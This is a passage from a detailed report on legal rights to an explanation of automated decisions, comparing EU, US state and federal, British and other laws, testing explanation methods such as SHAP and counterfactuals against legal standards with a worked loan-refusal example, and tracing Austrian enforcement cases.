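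Article 111(2), which was also amended, bears on both readings. It covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the date on which Chapter III applies. "This Regulation" applies to the operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. This wording weakens the argument about definitions, since the term "high-risk" is used for systems before the classification rules apply. But it creates a larger obstacle for anyone who wants to use the right now. Chapter III applies from 2 December 2027, so every system in use today predates it, and none can have undergone the required changes yet. Taken literally, Article 111(2) prevents people from using Article 86 against any current deployer of a listed system.

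A lender that kept the same model after December 2027 without significantly changing its design could remain exempt indefinitely, because only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. However, recital 39 of the amending regulation bases the exemption on the time providers need and the certificates they would otherwise have to obtain. Neither reason has much to do with telling an applicant why she was rejected, so a court could limit Article 111(2) to the product rules, but it would have to depart from the plain wording.

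No court or authority appears to have decided the question. Two national courts have asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes one of the cases, in which a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills and he objected to its automatic calculation of fees. The court in Sofia sent 17 questions about consumer law and the AI Act. It may never get an answer on Article 86, because calculating phone bills is not a use listed in Annex III. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86, and that both had problems other than timing.

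Read together, Articles 113 and 111(2) favour deployers, although Article 113 alone could reasonably be read to support the earlier date. A rejected job applicant would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. She can safely mention it in a letter, but should base her request on the GDPR wherever she can. Borrowers lose less from the delay because the Consumer Credit Directive already applies.

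### The proposal to change Article 22

The AI Act amendment was part of a larger package, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, at the start of Article 22 of the GDPR, with a list of cases in which organisations may make such decisions. The three cases are the same as today: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

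The main practical change is to the contract exception. A lender that relies on it today has to show that the automated decision is necessary, and a borrower can reply that an employee could have made it. Under the proposal, the decision can count as necessary even if a human could have made it, so lenders could automate refusals with less legal risk. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention, to contest the decision, and to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). A lender that replaced its loan officers with an automated system would find it harder to deny that it owed borrowers an explanation.

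The change is not law. The consultancy usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the other parts of the package are still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. Until the EU adopts a new text, the current Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

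## Whether current methods meet the legal standard

European law describes the explanation it wants in ordinary words and names no method. A lender that uses SHAP or a counterfactual program has to work out for itself whether the output would satisfy a court. It can start by turning each legal phrase into a property that an explanation either has or lacks:

| Words in the law | Property | Test in the loan example |
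|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" information (GDPR) | The person can use it to contest the decision | She learns that her file contains a late payment |
| "Intelligible" (GDPR) | A lay reader understands it | She can say in her own words what counted against her |
| Procedure "actually applied" (Court of Justice) | It is faithful to the calculation made that day | The same model, given the same file, produces 35 again |
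| "Main elements of the decision" (AI Act) | It covers the whole decision, including any human part | She learns the cut-off of 60 and what the loan officer did |

This reading of "meaningful" follows a point by Edwards and Veale, recounted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Even an accurate attribution isn't meaningful in this sense if it doesn't help the person who receives it challenge the decision or get her data corrected. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) sets a similar bar for contestability, requiring enough information to support a demand that the decision be revoked.

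No method passes all four tests. A feature attribution can be faithful once the lender has fixed a reference, but it does not include the cut-off or the entries in her file. A counterfactual is easy to read and check, but it covers only the inputs it changes. An anchor gives a rule that was enough for refusal but does not show how far she fell short. An interpretable model shows the calculation, though a long calculation may be hard to follow. A language model's paragraph of reasons is pleasant to read but may have little to do with what the model computed. A method that examines only the model cannot show whether the officer considered anything else.

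*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view after looking beyond the AI Act to data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of people who manage others' affairs. It finds that each field of law requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods fall short mainly on correctness (the paper's term for faithfulness) and on estimates of how confident a reader can be in the explanation. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber also examines the gap between the legal and technical literature.

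### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to quantify how well these methods meet the Act's requirements. The legal expert among them sorted the Act's explanation duties by who receives the explanation, what it covers and when it is due. For each duty, the team marked faithfulness, robustness and complexity as mandatory, desirable or unspecified.

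The researchers focused on methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT proposed the initial ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing them against the literature. A formula combines the ratings with the requirements of a given legal article to produce a compliance score between 0 and 1.

DiCE is a program that produces a varied set of counterfactuals. The decision tree here imitates a black box rather than making the decision.

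| Method | Includes only what mattered | Omits nothing that mattered | Similar cases get similar explanations | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Of the ten methods, SHAP scores highest for faithfulness and LIME lowest. The order can change with the legal duty, since anchors would rank higher under an article that mainly required brevity.

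Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores only compare these methods with each other and don't prove compliance. Another reason for caution is that SHAP's two scores of five apply to exact values, which lenders often only approximate. Even exact values depend on which reference applicant the lender picks. And the scores rate methods in general, whereas a court will ask about one explanation given to one person.

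The exercise is also little help to a lender judging whether explanations are intelligible, because it covers how methods extract information but not how that information is presented to the reader. It excludes interpretable models that make the decisions themselves, too. The decision tree gets a 2 for including only what mattered, partly because it can misrepresent the model it imitates, but a lender that used the tree to make its decisions would not have that problem.

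### What lawyers made of sample explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked academics and practitioners who work on AI and law to judge several kinds of explanation against the GDPR. The explanations were for credit decisions made by an invented bank using a black box. They included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which point to similar applicants who got a different result. Nine participants completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six.

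The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation was lawful depended closely on how much it would help the customer exercise her rights. They also raised the conflict of interest between a bank that chooses what to disclose and a customer who wants to challenge it.

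Nine people are too few to represent a profession, and the researchers designed the study before the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. But the result is hard to dismiss, because these readers knew both the law and the technology better than almost any loan applicant. Górski reports similar reactions in his earlier work, where lawyers who were shown text with the most influential passages highlighted were unsure what to make of it because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

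### Górski's case for justification

From such results, Górski concludes that the law should demand something else. His argument has three premises:

1. "Explanation", as XAI researchers use the word, is a technical term that arose from the needs of developers.
2. A consumer needs knowledge she can act on, so that she can understand the system and protect her interests.
3. The raw output of an explanation method, or a bare statement that the lender used AI, doesn't give her that knowledge.

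If the law accepts such output anyway, he argues, the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper and consumers gain nothing. He therefore wants courts and regulators to read the right broadly enough to include a justification. The lender would have to set out the facts of the case, the applicable legal and contractual rules, and a logical argument connecting them, in a form that both the applicant and a supervisory authority could examine. He compares the lender to a judge, who may nearly always follow an expert witness but cannot simply write that the expert has decided the case.

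The premise about developers is the weakest. LIME suits engineers, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed counterfactual explanations for the people affected. An explanation such as "You would have received the loan without the late payment" comes from a technical method, and the applicant can act on it. The legal experts' reactions suggest that the premise about raw output is sound for attributions. Together, the premises show that a lender has to do more than forward a program's output, but it may still need the program.

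A justification written after the event may hide what the model did. Suppose the lender's model had refused someone mainly because he applied at night. An employee could justify the refusal by citing his modest income, his debts and the lending policy in a well-argued letter in which every sentence was true, and the applicant would never learn that the time of his application had counted against him. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep them from inventing facts. Such rules might catch false statements but could still miss omissions, and language models often omit what changed their answers.

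Górski's position still holds despite this objection if the lender must give both a faithful explanation and a justification that addresses every factor the explanation identifies. The lender would then have to defend using the hour or stop using it. A justification alone would also fail the Court's test, because it need not describe the procedure actually applied.

A duty to justify the refusal would help the woman with the false late payment. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. The lender would have to show that late payments are relevant to lending, which it could easily do, but also that this one was accurately recorded, which it could not.

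Górski credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification for automated decisions. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board recommend that a controller tell people which categories of data it uses, why these are pertinent, how it builds a profile, why the profile is relevant and how the profile affects the decision. But a lender could list "payment history" as a category and explain why it is pertinent without telling an applicant that her file contains a late payment.

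Courts have sometimes accepted even less. An appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose only the overall weight of each factor, not how the factors applied to the individual. That is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's later ruling that a person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used.

### Whether machine reasoning can be justified at all

Engelfriet (2025), in *An Uninterpretable Right*, doubts that better explanations would help. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that a legal explanation presupposes that someone can trace causes and show that the result is right under a norm, and that most machine-learning systems allow neither because they infer from statistical patterns. Counterfactuals don't meet these requirements either, since they describe how the model's output varies, not why that output is legitimate. The paper proposes a four-part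 "legitimacy bridge" for judging whether an explanation is legally adequate, and concludes that explanations may help auditors but are not enough for legal accountability. Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, go further and argue that the difference between human and automated decisions makes explanation tools risky as well as insufficient, and that regulators should reconsider the right altogether.

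The mismatch is real for inputs such as the hour of an application, which may predict default without anyone knowing why. It is less serious for a late payment, because people at the lender chose to use payment records and set the cut-off at 60. They can give reasons for both choices, so the model doesn't need to apply legal reasoning itself. The lender can also be wrong about a fact in the file, and an applicant can prove this without knowing how the model works. Engelfriet's objection is therefore strongest for models with thousands of inputs that nobody selected, and weakest for the kinds of data lenders have long used.

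### A more modest reading of the law

The Court of Justice may have asked for less than these critics assume. It suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed the result could be enough, and it did not ask companies to prove that their models reason legitimately. Langenbucher therefore thinks, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, that such counterfactual explanations might help companies comply with the ruling. Lenders already have programs that produce them.

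Under this reading, the applicant has to accept a good deal without being able to check it. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions. They gain a right to an understandable explanation, but they can hardly assess the system independently, because the Court excluded detailed technical information and introduced a burdensome procedure for weighing trade secrets.

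A true counterfactual can also mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old woman with $4,000 in her account. Her bank rejects her application and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34, assuming that being two years older won't matter and that having a little more than $14,000 can't hurt. Either assumption could be wrong if the model is complicated.

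They propose that the provider work out how far the advice holds and say so on an "explanation card". A counterfactual x′ is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u, one pair for each input, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u, with l < x′ < u

where f(x) is the score and t is the cut-off. They prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative in the sense of their earlier work. A sample card, based on German credit records, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. It adds that this holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account, and warns that a new job or another dependant could change the result. Few customers would have guessed the condition about the checking account.

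The card makes it safer to rely on advice about reapplying, but it doesn't address whether the current decision was right. In the loan example, the lender's formula approves everyone without a late payment, whatever their income and debts, so the lender could guarantee them approval. That guarantee would help the applicant only if the lender also told her that the late payment was on her file.

### Two letters to the refused applicant

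The difference between reciting a method's output and explaining a decision is easiest to see in a letter. The lender could send her this one, which uses correct SHAP values:

> Your application scored 35, compared with 80 for our reference applicant. Of the 45-point difference, income accounts for 10 points, open debts for 15 and payment history for 20. We calculated these figures with a recognised method for explaining AI decisions.

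Or it could send this one:

> We refused your application because it scored 35 and we require 60. A computer program calculated the score, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal without considering anything else. The program used three facts. You told us your income, which is not above our threshold of €30,000. A credit bureau reported three open debts and a late payment of €85 to a phone company in March 2025. Every applicant starts with 70 points. We took off 10 for the debts, 15 for the late payment and 10 more for having both. An income above the threshold would have added 10. We count late payments because past borrowers who had them defaulted more often. Without the late payment, you would have scored 60 and received the loan. If any of this is wrong, or if we should consider something else, you can reply to this letter. An employee with the authority to change the decision will then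 review it and write to you with reasons. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The attribution letter is faithful in a narrow sense but fails the other tests. It refers to "payment history" without mentioning the late payment in her file. It also leaves out the cut-off, the officer's role and how to object.

Adding the cut-off of 60 would make the letter more misleading, even though every figure in it would be correct. She would naturally add the 20 points for payment history to her score of 35, get 55, and conclude that there was no point in disputing the late payment, even though she should win the dispute. Removing the late payment would raise her score to 60, because it would also remove the penalty for having both problems, half of which SHAP assigned to her debts.

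The longer letter passes all four tests. She will recognise that she never owed the phone company anything, and she can tell the lender which entry is wrong and what difference it made. The letter also gives a short justification, which she can challenge. The fact that past borrowers with late payments often defaulted supports the rule, but it doesn't justify applying the rule to her because of somebody else's late payment.

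She still has to trust the lender about the points and its past borrowers, and only an authority or a court could check either. The lender may dislike listing the points because the list reveals part of its model, but it could give the counterfactual instead and she would lose little that she needs. It may also dislike the sentence about the officer, which is close to an admission that the decision was solely automated, which would bring it under Article 22 of the GDPR.

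A lender using a black box could not list points, but it could still report the facts, the score and the cut-off. It could also rerun the model without the late payment and state the result. If the model had thirty inputs, the lender could limit the letter to the few recorded facts that mattered most and attach the full list. The sentence about the phone company may be the hardest to write, because the lender can include it only if someone recorded where the late payment came from.

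## Explanation duties in the United States, Britain and other countries

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person, a scorecard or a black box made the decision, so nobody has to establish how much a loan officer contributed.

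The reasons must be specific. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, publishes the official interpretation of the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal factor, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a lender refused someone mainly because he applied at night, it would have to tell him so. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against him. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the time was too short.

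### Turning a score into reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons behind a score, but the official interpretation describes two. In both, the lender calculates

shortfall = a comparison group's average points for a factor − the applicant's points for that factor

The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. The comparison group can be applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. Here are the figures for the refused loan applicant, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common and the first group contains only those who scored exactly 60:

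| Scorecard row | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Three or more debts | −10 | −10 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Late payment | −15 | 0 | 15 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| Both debts and late payment | −10 | 0 | 10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |

The late payment has the largest shortfall in one comparison and ties for the largest in the other, so the notice has to include it under either method. Her debts are a less certain reason. People who just passed also have debts, so when she is compared with them, hers matter only in combination with the late payment.

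For a scorecard without the interaction row, the all-applicants method gives the same figures as SHAP with the average applicant as its reference, apart from the sign. A lender with a black box may use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two described, and SHAP is an obvious candidate. The rule limits the lender's freedom to pick a convenient reference group, though "slightly above" leaves it some discretion. If this lender also included applicants who scored 65, all of whom have a late payment, the combination would rank first with a shortfall of 10 and the late payment second with 7.5.

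The interpretation adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. When a model uses hundreds of inputs, there may be no four that account for most of a refusal, in which case the lender has to group them. The lender could describe twenty inputs about spending as "purchasing history", which would be accurate but hard for the applicant to dispute.

### Sample forms and complex algorithms

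Regulation B comes with sample notices. According to the copy of its Appendix C on CustomsMobile, a reference site for federal regulations, lenders may design their own notices, but proper use of the sample forms for refusals satisfies the duty to give reasons. Form C-1 is a checklist of reasons, including "Length of employment" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", with a space for a reason that isn't listed.

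The checklist would help the loan applicant, because a tick beside "delinquent" obligations would alert her to the false late payment. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to tell her if it relied on a credit report and, if so, which bureau supplied it. She can then get a free copy, find the phone company's entry and dispute it. Neither law makes the lender reconsider her application afterwards, so she may have to apply again.

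The sample forms are less suitable for models that use unusual data. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed such models. A law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), explains that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. A second circular, in September 2023, warned lenders against ticking the closest item on the sample form when it did not reflect the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

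The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that goes beyond the statute or regulation, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. But lenders' duties don't depend on either circular. Regulation B still requires lenders to give the actual principal reasons and makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot work out the reasons cannot comply. The 2023 circular's call for detail is easier to contest, because the official interpretation accepts labels as short as "age of automobile".

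There is little direct evidence that these notices help people. The official interpretation cites no study for its view that more than four reasons would be unhelpful. The nearest evidence is a 2012 study for the Federal Trade Commission, in which about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a fifth disputed an entry and got a report corrected, and about one in twenty had an error that could have led to worse loan terms. People can therefore find mistakes once they see their files, but the study doesn't show how many refused applicants would read a notice, request a report and check it alone.

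### California

The federal credit laws don't cover most decisions about jobs, housing or education, but California's rules on automated decisions cover some of them. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. But businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions.

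Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares California's rules with Colorado's for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California's rules apply only to companies that have revenue of about $28 million a year or more, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The rules also don't apply if a person who understands the system's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

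A business that is covered has three main duties:

- Before using the system, it must tell people what the system is for, which categories of information affect the output, and how it would decide about someone who opts out.
- It must let people opt out or, with some exceptions, offer an appeal to a human reviewer. One exception is for hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't discriminate unlawfully.
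- On request, it must explain how the system processed the person's information to produce its output, what the outcome was and how the business used the output.

California's explanation on request is close to what European law requires for solely automated decisions. Many borrowers won't get it, because although the rules cover "financial or lending services," the state's privacy statute exempts personal information that financial institutions collect subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The refused loan applicant would probably have to rely on her federal notice. A tenant rejected by a large landlord's software has more to gain from the California rules.

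### Colorado

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit before the governor signed a narrower replacement in May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It has no minimum company size, but it exempts many insurers and health-care organisations. It covers a system if the output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, so a lender could not avoid the law just by having a loan officer sign off on the system's decisions.

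The organisation must give notice that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask for instructions on correcting false data and for a human review. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the power to change the decision and not simply default to the system's output.

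The organisation has to review a decision only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a lender could argue that it need not review a decision on a small loan. The organisation can also withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person that it has done so.

The statute doesn't say that the person must receive the reasons for the decision. The attorney general has to fill in such details by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and required the principal reasons, any score that was among them, and the data behind it. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that he must pay a larger deposit because he scored 82 out of 100 for risk of property damage, based on his rental history and credit score. Under the draft, an organisation that could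 not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. The CFPB took the same position in its withdrawn circular, but only for credit decisions.

The draft required less detail. Under it, "the applicant's health condition information" counted as a specific reason, although that label doesn't tell the applicant which condition, or whether the record is right. Thornhill, commenting for Contestability, objects to labels of this kind and asks organisations to separate the factors that produced the system's output from their own reasons for acting on it.

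The draft's most useful provision for the loan applicant would require the lender to name, on request, every source of her data, including the original source behind any intermediary. She would learn about both the credit bureau and the phone company. A lender that sends the federal credit notice need not send a separate one for Colorado, but the draft would require it to add the information about sources and rights.

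The department revised the draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The revised draft still requires organisations to name their sources, and it assumes they know where their suppliers got their data. The Chamber considers this unworkable and wants organisations to disclose only categories such as "public records". It also objects to giving people their scores, because they might use them to work out how a model operates.

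The Chamber's other main objection is to the draft's presumption that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw argues that a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Reviewers often defer to machines and only the organisation has the records, so it seems reasonable to make the organisation produce them.

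Consumer groups think the rules are too lenient. EPIC, a privacy group, told the hearing on 26 October that many provisions would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt, so an applicant with an ordinary complaint in early 2027 may get little help.

### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles:

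- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. In judging this, a controller must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling.
- Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. They generally need explicit consent or a legal basis tied to substantial public interest.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
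- Article 22D allows the government to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and on the safeguards.

The main change is that organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions in the old Article 22 for most automated decisions. A lender using income, debts and payment records can now rely on most of the ordinary grounds for processing data, including its legitimate interests, if it provides the safeguards.

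The reform makes it easier for lenders to automate refusals but leaves unclear how well they must explain them. Article 22C refers to "information about" the decision but doesn't mention reasons. An applicant can still use her right of access to request meaningful information about the logic involved. But the Court of Justice decided SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider those rulings but need not follow them. A British applicant therefore can't be sure that she is entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her, or that a credit bureau's score counts as a decision.

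### Australia, Brazil, China and South Korea

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making that decision. The policy must list the kinds of information and decisions involved. A refused loan applicant could read in the policy that the lender uses payment records, but this duty doesn't entitle her to learn what her own records contained.

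Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including credit profiles. On request, the controller must give clear information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to trade secrecy. If it refuses on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The law doesn't require a human to carry out the review, so a lender could argue that running the program again is enough.

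In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects her rights and interests. She can also refuse a decision made only by automated means. The article doesn't specify what the explanation must contain.

South Korea has several overlapping rights to an explanation. Its general data protection law has let people demand an explanation of fully automated decisions with significant effects since March 2024. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds a broader principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The credit information law is the most useful to borrowers, who can ask for the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria and an outline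 of the data behind it. They can also have wrong data corrected and request a recalculation. American credit laws lack this right to request a recalculation, which would help someone with a stranger's late payment on her file.

### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Content | Who must answer | Deadline | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Refusal of credit, by any method | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | Lender | 30 days from a complete application | Federal agencies; the applicant can sue |
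| California | Significant decision without human involvement | How the system processed her data, the outcome and how the business used the output | Covered business | 45 days from a request, extendable to 90 | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | The decision and the system's role; data sources on request; draft rules add principal reasons | Organisation using the system | 30 days from the decision | Attorney general only |
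| Britain | Significant solely automated decision | Information about the decision; meaningful information about the logic on request | Controller | One month for an access request | Data protection regulator; the person can sue |
| Australia | Use of a program in decisions with significant effects | Kinds of data and decisions, in a privacy policy | Organisation covered by the Privacy Act | No individual answer | Privacy regulator |
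| Brazil | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | Criteria and procedures | Controller | None in the article | Data protection authority; the person can sue |
| China | Automated decision with a significant effect | An explanation, with no set content | Organisation handling the data | None in the article | Regulators; the person can sue if refused |
| South Korea (general data law) | Fully automated decision with a significant effect | An explanation of the decision | Controller | 30 days, extendable | Data protection commission |

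## How explanation rights are enforced, and where enforcement fails

Most explanation laws let a person complain to a regulator, go to court or both when a company won't explain its decision. The best-documented attempts, made under the GDPR in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, tend to follow the same course, and claims have stalled at every stage. Someone finds out that a machine was involved in a decision and asks for an explanation. The company refuses or sends something vague, so she complains or sues. The company then argues that it made no automated decision, or that the details are secret. If she wins, an authority or court orders the company to explain, and if it ignores the order, somebody has to force it to comply.

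### Finding out and asking

Many people never invoke their right to an explanation. According to PPC Land, a news site that covers marketing and data law, a survey of residents by the Dutch data protection authority found that almost 40% did not know they could demand human intervention in automated decisions. There is little reason to think people know their right to an explanation any better, though the figure does not cover it.

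Enforcement is also harder when companies don't disclose that a decision was automated. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority upheld a complaint by a man who had applied online to an energy supplier. According to the redacted decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), a credit agency had unlawfully subjected him to an automated decision by calculating and passing on a risk score. The agency had not told him about the automated decision-making or properly answered his access request. The authority gave the agency four weeks to comply and, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, banned it from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent. The ban covers only his data, so other people would presumably have to file their own complaints.

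A regulator can investigate without a complaint, which is the only way to help people who don't suspect anything. But Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, announced in July 2025 that it would open such investigations only when it had a sufficiently concrete suspicion of a serious breach (*DSB Newsletter Nr. 02*, 2025). It also said it would pay special attention to groups such as children and employees, and send more letters reminding companies of their duties.

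### The Vienna credit case

CK, whose case led the Court of Justice to recognise a right to an explanation, at least knew there was something to ask about. The mobile operator that refused her a €10-a-month contract had told her that her credit standing was too low.

She won an early ruling on 23 October 2019, when the Federal Administrative Court gave the credit bureau two weeks to provide meaningful information about the logic involved or adequately justify why it could not. The bureau did neither, and on 13 January 2020 the City of Vienna refused to enforce the decision because it considered the bureau's earlier answers sufficient.

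The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the city's administrative court, found that the officials had no power to do this because their job was to enforce the decision, not reconsider it. The court also thought those answers were very probably false, since the good rating the bureau reported did not fit the phone company's refusal.

The officials did face a difficulty, though, because under Austrian law an enforcement order must leave no doubt about what the other side has to do. A bailiff can tell whether someone has paid €500, but not whether a paragraph about credit scoring is "meaningful". Austrian courts can enforce a vague duty if specialists can say what it requires, so the Vienna court appointed a professor, who reported in February 2022. He concluded that a court could make the duty specific only by requiring the bureau to disclose CK's data and the calculation it had applied to them.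 Only the bureau could supply these, so if it kept refusing, the remedy would be a daily penalty until it did.

The professor also designed a test of whether the explanation was true. The bureau would list at least 100 scores calculated with the same rule as CK's, where possible from within six months of it, and say who had ordered each one. The court could let the bureau document as few as 25 of them in full. The bureau would have to explain every score that its stated formula failed to reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to its systems.

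Checking an explanation requires other people's scores, because a false formula can easily fit a single case. Suppose the lender in the loan example told the refused applicant that it had taken 35 points off her starting 70 because of her debts, and none for the late payment. That gives her real score of 35, so she could not detect the lie from her own figures. She could detect it by comparing her case with just one other, that of someone with the same income and debts but no late payment, whose real score is 60 but would be 35 under the false formula.

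The Court of Justice's February 2025 ruling did not give CK a right to run this test herself. But a judge who examines the protected material could probably make the comparison with an expert's help, without showing CK anyone else's score.

By then, more than five years had passed since the final decision in her favour, and the Vienna court still had to decide what the bureau must do. No later ruling in her case appears to be public, so it is unknown whether CK ever got a proper explanation of why she was refused a €10 phone contract.

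### The order of May 2025

Another Austrian did obtain an order soon after the Court of Justice's ruling. On 28 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the Federal Administrative Court gave a credit agency four weeks to explain its scoring to him or face enforcement. The agency was apparently the one CK had dealt with, since the merger dates match, but the order does not cover her.

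He had complained in December 2018. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's order suspending the case, *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), summarises the agency's defence. The agency denied making automated decisions about him, although he pointed out that it had admitted in other proceedings to making them. It said it held no current score for him but acknowledged that it had previously supplied a rating of 2.02. It named income, payment behaviour and line of business as the main factors, and said it assumed a higher risk of default for young people. It argued that everything else was a trade secret.

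The court asked the agency several times for the supposedly secret material, but the agency did not hand it over or specify which information was a trade secret. The court rejected the defence, which seems right, because otherwise a company's most effective way to protect a secret would be to withhold it even from the judge.

### Proving that a machine decided

Austria's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since made such orders harder to get. Its ruling of 11 June 2026 concerned a man who had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021. In January 2022 the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and in November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order. The Federal Administrative Court found that a mail-order company had looked up the man's score on 14 April 2019, and that a poor score could make the company's system automatically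 refuse payment by invoice or instalments.

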